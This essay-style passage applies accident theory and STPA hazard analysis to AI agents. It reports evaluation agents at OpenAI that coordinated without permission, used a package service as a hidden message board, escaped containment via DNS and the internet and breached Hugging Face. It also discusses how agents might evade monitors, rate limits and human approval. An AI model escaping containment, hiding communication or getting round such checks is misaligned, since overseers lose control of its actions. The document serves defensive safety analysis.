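OpenAI's automated monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The evaluations also ran without many of the protections used in OpenAI's public products. In a test built after the incident, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A company therefore cannot judge how safe a model is without specifying the system around it, as Leveson argued about valves in a chemical plant.

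These findings resemble Three Mile Island, where engineers had described the danger but their warnings never reached the control room. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. A laboratory that runs thousands of evaluations must also see many false alarms. That defence is weaker here because some warnings did reach people who could act on them. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule, and the employees said the company added no new security measures.

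Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour, and neglect the design of the tests and managers' decisions, may help the company defend itself. Their point matters for prevention as well as blame. Nobody had planned for the agents to coordinate, but after late May someone knew they could. Research on multi-agent behaviour might have helped people plan for coordination, but responding to it once it was known required a clear rule about who stops an evaluation.

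### Normal accident theory applied to AI

Several researchers had expected AI to produce accidents of the kind Perrow described. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. These systems are complex because people cannot see how a model reaches its decisions and must infer hidden interactions from the system's overall behaviour. When something goes wrong, the fault may lie in a sensor, the training data or an attacker's input, and operators may struggle to tell which. They may also fail to recognise near misses, and so be unable to learn from them.

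AI systems become tightly coupled when they are connected and act quickly. In financial markets, computer networks and war, they can act on one another's decisions faster than a person can step in. Maas warned that competing military systems could escalate a conflict in a "flash war". He added that competition makes the danger worse, since a slower, more careful system may lose.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence accidents waiting to happen?*, regarded AI systems as already highly complex and expected them to become tightly coupled as different algorithms began to interact directly. They concluded that a normal accident was only a matter of time, a prediction as hard to disprove as Perrow's original claim.

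Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a procedure that a company can follow before it uses an AI system. For each thing the system controls, the company rates coupling and interactions and reads off the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

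The company also estimates how quickly the AI's output takes effect, how well people can see what it is doing, how often they look, and how easily they can correct it. If correction is hard and the system cannot be switched off, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that does not use AI.

When the procedure was tried on a robot vacuum cleaner, the robot's movement around the house was rated a medium accident risk, with expected damage of at most a few hundred dollars. A note later had to be added that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. The procedure makes the search for trouble more orderly, but people still have to imagine what might go wrong.

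The ratings are also vague about coupling, as Perrow was. He meant a lack of slack, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy mainly rate the number and strength of the AI's connections. They rate the vacuum cleaner as moderately coupled because it constantly senses the room, although its owner can pick it up. An agent whose only connection is to a bank account would have very little slack.

### Where the theory fits badly

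Perrow wrote about valves, pumps and the people who ran them. Unlike a valve or a pump, an AI agent that meets an obstacle may try another way to complete its task. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

Safeguards that stop random faults are less reliable against agents that keep trying. Suppose three independent barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop a given action. A random fault then has a one in a million chance of getting through all three. If an agent makes 1,000 different attempts, its chance of getting through at least once is about 0.1%. If a group of agents makes a million attempts and shares what it learns, the chance is at least 63%. Perrow said that accidents are rare because they need several unlucky conditions at once, but a persistent agent can search for those conditions.

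Williams and Yampolskiy added separate scales for an AI's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its ability to escape confinement, because traditional risk analysis does not cover these dangers. For AI above a certain level, they advised companies to set up their computer security as if facing a weak human adversary. In 2021 they reserved the top level of the escape scale, the ability to break through most security, for a future AI with general intelligence. They would now need to rate some existing agents much higher than they expected.

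The ability to adapt can also make a system safer. Perrow thought that people in loosely coupled systems could often improvise their way out of trouble, and agents can sometimes do the same. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the others were going beyond their task and refused to take part, which a mechanical part such as a pump cannot do. But the refusals did not stop the rest of the group, and other agents dropped their objections when one of the group told them to go ahead.

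Many uses of AI are also loosely coupled. If an agent drafts a contract that a lawyer reads the next day, the lawyer has plenty of time to catch a mistake. Maas gives the example of algorithms that advise on prison sentences. They can be badly biased, but institutions act on their advice slowly enough for someone to check it. Such a system can still steadily harm many people, a kind of harm that Perrow's theory of sudden accidents does not cover.

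Human approval gives a system slack only if people keep checking what they approve. Maas cites the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War, and argues that operators can come to approve a machine's wrong requests out of habit. A company that calls its AI system loosely coupled because a person must approve every action should therefore find out how often that person refuses.

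The Hugging Face breach only partly fits Perrow's theory. It involved hidden interactions among many agents, which spread what they learned faster than staff understood it. But Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone had tried very hard to be safe. He would probably have classed the breach with Fukushima, as a management failure that complexity and coupling made worse.

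His chart also leaves out who can intervene. Every plant he studied had a control room. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts groups of agents by how much authority their owners share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may follow agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. OpenAI's evaluations began in the first situation, and the company could have stopped every agent. The two booksellers were in the second. Neither could change the other's rule, but Amazon could have limited prices. If the sellers' agents had met on the open internet, there would have been no marketplace to do so.

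## Keeping a system within limits without fully understanding it

Engineers have often run machines before they understood them. Around 1800, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines that used high-pressure steam, which made them smaller and more powerful than James Watt's. Watt thought high pressure was too dangerous. One of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed several men. American steamboat builders adopted the new engines, and the US Commissioner of Patents later counted 233 steamboat boiler explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed about 2,500 people.

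People disagreed about why steamboat boilers exploded. One popular theory was that an overheated boiler split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test boilers. It disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to burst a boiler. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. The second law capped the working pressure and required inspectors to test every boiler each year at a pressure above that cap. It also required a safety valve out of the crew's reach, because crews had been weighing valves down to gain speed. Explosions became less common after the 1852 law passed.

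Congress capped the pressure in steam boilers in the 1850s, while physicists were still working out the theory of heat. It lacked a full explanation of the steam engine, but it needed to know that pressure burst boilers and roughly how much the iron could bear. In a 1992 talk, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson compared software with these engines and noted that early safety devices had often disappointed because their inventors did not understand what happened inside a boiler. Trained models are harder to limit because nobody has found a single quantity in them, like pressure, that an inspector could cap. Engineers can still limit what a model is connected to and how fast it can act.

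### Removing a hazard before controlling it

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they try to make it smaller or rarer, then to control it, and finally to limit the damage when control fails. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal shows why the order matters. The plant stored about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical it used to make pesticide. It had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. On the night of the leak, the refrigeration was off, the flare was out of service and the scrubber could not neutralise all the gas.

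All three were controls, and controls need money and attention for as long as the hazard exists. Chemists knew how to make the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate. Even with the original process, the plant could have used the chemical as it was made and stored very little. The same order applies to an AI agent that answers customers' emails.

| Preference | Chemical plant | AI agent answering emails |
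|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Use a process without the poison | Give the agent no access to card numbers |
| Reduce it | Store a few kilograms, not 40 tonnes | Show it one customer's record at a time |
| Control it | Cool the tank and burn off leaks | Scan outgoing messages for card numbers |
| Limit the damage | Keep housing away from the plant | Cancel exposed cards quickly |

An agent that never receives card numbers cannot leak them, even if its training went badly. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI research pays too little attention to designs like this. Most familiar safeguards, such as alignment training, filters and monitoring after release, are instead controls. Kroll and colleagues also complain that some of these controls shift responsibility for safety to front-line developers and customers.

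Removing access also makes a system less useful. An agent without card numbers cannot resolve a disputed payment, so someone has to decide whether that service is worth the risk. A company that starts by adding filters may never make that decision.

### Buying time to correct mistakes

When engineers cannot remove a hazard, they can loosen the coupling around it so that people have longer to respond. Air traffic controllers, for example, usually keep airliners at the same cruising altitude at least five nautical miles apart. An aircraft flying 30 knots faster than the one ahead needs ten minutes to close that gap, while two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each would close it in about 19 seconds.

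Distance alone is a poor measure of how much time a controller has to correct a mistake. Controllers normally put aircraft flying in opposite directions at different altitudes, at least 1,000 feet apart, so most aircraft at one level are moving roughly the same way. These aircraft usually approach each other slowly, so a controller who forgets about one for a minute will often have several more minutes to notice.

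Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors, which limits how far trouble can spread. Each sector has its own controllers, who must accept an aircraft from the neighbouring sector before it enters. When an airport is full, managers delay flights to it before they take off. Passengers lose time, but the aircraft can wait safely on the ground instead of using up fuel in the air.

Software can use the same approach. If the two booksellers' programs had been limited to raising a price by 10% a week, the textbook would have taken more than two years to get from $40 to $1 million, and somebody would probably have noticed. Neither seller would have needed to understand the other's program for the limit to work.

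### Leveson's hazard analysis

Decoupling is easier once engineers know which connections are dangerous. Leveson developed a method for finding them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Her 2018 handbook with John Thomas divides it into four steps.

Analysts first identify the losses the system's owners will not accept and the hazards that could lead to them. At a level crossing, one loss is a death and one hazard is a car on the track as a train approaches. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as a rule that the barriers must be down before a train arrives.

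Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. It includes managers and regulators as well as machines. Each controller acts on a picture of the process it controls, and that picture can be wrong, as the operators' picture of the relief valve was at Three Mile Island.

The analysts then take each command and look for four ways in which it could create a hazard:

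- the controller does not give the command when it is needed
- the controller gives the command when it is unsafe
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or continues too long

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. The controller may have bad information or a faulty procedure, or the equipment may not carry out a correct command.

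These steps apply even when no part has broken. Analysts using them on Mars Polar Lander would have had to list "engines stop before touchdown" as a command given too early, even if they knew nothing about false signals from the legs. They would still have had to trace that command back to the stored sensor reading, but they would have had guidance on where to look, which the project's separate teams lacked.

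### An AI agent that changes server settings

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to adjust the settings on its 200 servers. The agent reads the monitoring data, decides on a change and sends it to a configuration program, which applies it to the servers. Engineers supervise the agent and can change settings themselves.

The owners name two losses: customers cannot place orders, and the shop loses customers' data. The shop needs 150 working servers at its busiest times, so one hazard is having fewer. Another is a setting that deletes records the shop still needs. The agent's main command, "change this setting", can go wrong in all four ways.

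| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | Errors rise after a change, but the agent does not undo it |
| Unsafe | The agent cuts the memory allowance of servers that are already full |
| Wrong time or order | It sends customers to new servers before their settings arrive |
| Wrong duration | It stops halfway, leaving two groups of servers that cannot work together |

An unsafe change could reach too many servers if the monitoring system reports average errors every five minutes and the agent can change one server every two seconds. By the time the first report arrives, the agent may have changed 150 servers. Even a very capable model could do this, because the information it needed would not exist yet.

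The same outcome can happen in other ways. The monitoring system may count a server as healthy because it responds, even though every order on it fails. An attacker may have planted an instruction in an error message that the agent reads. Or another program may be shutting down spare servers to save electricity while the agent works. Both actions are sensible, but together they leave too few servers.

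These scenarios lead to limits that the configuration program can enforce regardless of what the agent decides, starting with permissions. The agent may change only a dozen named settings, each within a fixed range. It has no access to backups, security rules, its own permissions or the configuration program. It cannot start a change while another program is adding or removing servers.

If the rate limit allows at most 40 servers to have an unconfirmed change at any time, at least 160 stay on proven settings, ten more than the shop needs. The program could apply a change to 2 servers, then 8, then 30, and then four groups of 40. With ten minutes of monitoring after each group, the whole change takes 70 minutes instead of under seven. During that time the program also checks that test orders succeed, not only that the servers respond.

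Reversibility covers faults that appear later. The program keeps the previous settings and restores them unless the health checks pass within ten minutes. Juniper's routers have long had a similar feature, which undoes an engineer's change unless the engineer confirms it within a set time, ten minutes by default. This is particularly useful when the change has cut off the engineer's own access. In the shop, restoring the settings automatically also deals with an agent that fails to undo its mistake or that somebody switches off halfway through.

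But restoring a setting does not always reverse its effects. If the agent shortens how long the shop keeps its records from a year to a day, the servers may delete almost twelve months of records within minutes, and changing the setting back will not recover them. The shop should either take that setting off the agent's list or make the servers hold deleted records for 30 days before erasing them.

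The engineers needed to know a lot about the servers to choose these limits, but very little about the model. The limits also make the shop slower to respond to emergencies. If a security flaw needs an urgent fix, waiting 70 minutes could be more dangerous than exceeding the limit, so a person needs a way to override it. The company should count how often people use the override, because if staff use it every day, it has become their normal way of working.

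### What the method has found in AI systems

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an existing plan for containing a model that might secretly work against the AI company using it. The analysis identified causes of failure that a less structured review could miss. Mylius recommended STPA as a check on the measures AI companies already use, such as capability tests and emergency procedures. The study was a worked analysis on paper and did not measure whether companies that use STPA have fewer accidents.

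STPA also does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, point out that researchers who recommend it for AI use it to identify risks and leave evaluating those risks to other methods. The usual risk formula describes each possible accident by its likelihood and consequences, and has no term for how well people, machines and organisations work together.

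One example is a port where ships take on liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators a chance to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. A safer version adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the usual formula, both additions count as preventing missed warnings, and they would count just as much if nobody had trained the operators to interpret the monitor's alarms.

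Flehmig and colleagues propose multiplying the risk by a number between 0 and 2, which is below 1 if the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together well and above 1 if they do not. They identify a real gap, but the number would be hard to estimate, and the range seems too narrow because a poor fit could at most double the risk. On the 737 MAX, a poor fit between the software and what pilots knew about it turned one bad sensor reading into a crash, and doubling the risk would understate that effect.

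Analysts can miss a hazard even when they are looking for problems of that kind. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It estimated each patient's medical needs from the cost of their past treatment. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had thought about racial bias but had not seen that their choice of measure would cause it. STPA might have helped by making them list what the model did not observe, but someone would still have had to question whether cost was a fair measure of illness.

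### Safety cases

Once engineers have found hazards and chosen limits, they need to persuade someone else that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

In a case for the server agent, engineers might claim that no change it makes will put more than 40 servers out of action. This claim depends on three smaller ones. The first is that the configuration program enforces the limit, which the engineers can prove. The second is that the health checks detect bad changes, which the engineers can test by making bad changes on purpose. If the checks catch 60 out of 60 bad changes, the engineers can be 95% confident that the checks miss fewer than about 5% of such changes. The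 third is that the agent has no other way to reach the servers. The evidence for this may be only that a team of testers looked for another way and did not find one.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of the claims it depends on. If it depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Readers may pay most attention to the proof because it is the most impressive part, but the untested route to the servers is much more likely to cause trouble.

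The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. Leveson has proposed that safety cases should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

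Evidence from one setting may also be of little use in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had performed well on the KC-46, a military tanker, and that this was sufficient. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. The people responsible for Ariane 5's guidance units had reasoned similarly.

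Both problems are worse for AI. A test is evidence about a model with the instructions and tools it had at the time, and developers often change all three. A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning of the company's most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own emergent complexity.

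That is a fair description of the difficulty. A nuclear regulator who received a weak safety case could keep the reactor shut, but an AI company that treats the safety case as an aspiration still has to say what it will do when the argument falls short.

### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI set out part of its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. Models now have to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, reports that the company may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence does not meet its standard.

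During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When it trains its most advanced models, it limits each model's permissions, runs the model in a virtual machine that separates it from the host computer, and uses further barriers to cut the whole group of computers off from the internet.

One of these barriers had failed two months earlier. On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an agent found a flaw in the settings of DNS, the internet's address book, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the agent took 2.5 hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its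 most capable models until 1 October and then blocked the DNS route in two independent layers.

The company also built a central system for stopping models, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. The system covers all of the company's research computing and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 explains that the halt takes effect in the computers that run the model. The halt therefore does not depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function, or on the model obeying. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too.

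The shorter delay makes a large difference when many agents work at once. Suppose 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, each take one action every five seconds. They would take 18 million actions in two and a half hours, compared with 70,000 in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, and a faster switch would not have shortened that part. OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically in response to one signal, when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Someone would still need to judge a less clear signal, such as agents leaving one another odd messages.

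Stopping a model's output also does not undo what the model has done. A program that an agent has started on another company's computer will keep running. Halting is safe in research mainly because a training run can wait. If a hospital depended on the same model to run its ventilation, stopping it within 35 seconds might be the more dangerous choice, as the power cut was at Delos.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

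Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to do this, with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on speed. He still opposes stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

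One of the speed limits is a wait before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now. The company also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest to improve its safeguards.

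A fixed wait for each new generation of models matters more as development speeds up. If a generation takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI shortens the work to 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle. A company that waits 14 days per generation can complete at most 26 generations a year, however quickly it builds them. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the maximum is four to six.

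Critics think 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares a 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes there might be six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

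Amodei argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. But the benefit depends on what people can find out and act on in that time. OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating without permission in late May, and the company still had not dealt with it when the agents breached Hugging Face in July. A two-week wait would have ended long before the breach. The commitment also covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could use the new model for safety research right away, and people may disagree about which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

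### How much understanding is necessary

Perrow would have abandoned some systems that were impractical to redesign and whose accidents could kill hundreds of people. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping applied a similar rule to one use of AI in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without knowing how a language model works, because it was enough to know that a mistake would be catastrophic and that there would be no time to correct it.

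Leveson's approach leaves more systems in use. She proposes that engineers identify unsafe behaviour and build constraints that prevent it. This works well for the server agent because every change has to pass through one program. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations need safety staff with real authority and people willing to raise objections, because managers under pressure can remove the constraints engineers add.

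The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it, and think people can limit its power without limiting its capability. They recommend familiar measures such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also want society to become more resilient to failures nobody predicted. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they think defences such as email filters are a better place to stop fraud.

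Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to hand over control to AI slowly in dangerous work, partly because regulators and customers would insist on it. That may still be true of hospitals, but it looks less likely inside AI companies. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models OpenAI's staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI gave the models this broad access because it makes them more useful, even though the company itself calls the step a large change in risk.

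Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people must learn to see what is happening inside powerful models before they become central to the economy and national security. He described a race between interpretability and capability, and hoped that researchers could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Interpretability has since become more useful, but the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. In his November essay, Amodei says control depends on several things, including the ability to look inside a model, careful training, and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

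The history of boilers partly supports both sides. The law of 1852 worked without a theory of heat, as Leveson or Narayanan and Kapoor might expect. But it would have worked much worse if Congress had believed the hydrogen theory, because inspectors would have looked for the wrong danger.

How much people need to understand a model depends on how much freedom they give it. If a model can act only through a narrow gate, engineers need to understand the gate but not the model. This is roughly OpenAI's position during research, when it relies mainly on containment. Once staff use the model outside the sandbox, the company relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring, and therefore on evidence about the model itself. Amodei's argument is strongest here, because an assistant with access to a company's messages and code can do harm in too many permitted ways for a list of forbidden actions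 to cover.

### Limits on a system that can plan

Steamboat crews who wanted to win races looked for ways around their boilers' safety valves, so the law required a valve they could not reach. An instruction to leave it alone would have depended on the crews' goodwill. Limits on an AI agent should also be tested for whether they depend on its cooperation, because an agent, unlike a boiler, might look for a way around them. A written rule against changing security settings is useful only if the agent follows it, but an agent without the password cannot change them even if it tries.

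Hazard analysis becomes harder too. A control structure shows the connections that engineers know about, but an agent may create another through a component they included for a different purpose. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had access to an internal service that supplied software packages. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agents wrote files to the service, used it as a message board, and later reached the internet through it. An analyst who drew the service as a source of packages would have had no reason to include instructions between agents among the commands to examine.

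Engineers can treat anything that two agents can both write to as a possible channel between them, and remove it where they can. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of its containment, which uses the same planning ability that caused the problem. This search cannot show that no way out exists, and a later model may find one that today's strongest models missed.

Some of the server agent's limits need changing if the agent might try to get around them. The dozen settings it can change may each be safe alone but harmful in combination. With ten possible values each, they have a trillion combinations, which is far too many to check, but it would be practical to test every group of four or five settings. The 40-server limit works only if bad changes show up within ten minutes. An agent trying to cause an outage could choose a setting that does no harm until the next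 busy weekend, when all 200 servers would have it. The engineers could keep 20% of the servers on the old settings for a month, though they would then have to run two versions.

A limit on failed attempts also helps. In the earlier example of three barriers, an agent that made 1,000 attempts had about a 0.1% chance of getting through. If the system shuts the agent down after ten refusals, its chance falls to 0.001%. But this calculation assumes that the agent has to try each route to learn whether it works. A more capable agent may rule out most routes by reasoning and try the unblocked one first.

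Human approval is also easier to get around than a locked valve. An agent can describe a risky change as routine, perhaps sincerely, and the engineer who approves it may have no other information. The configuration program can help by using the command itself, not the agent's summary, to show the engineer exactly which settings will change and on how many servers. The engineer then has to understand only the change, which is much easier than understanding the agent.
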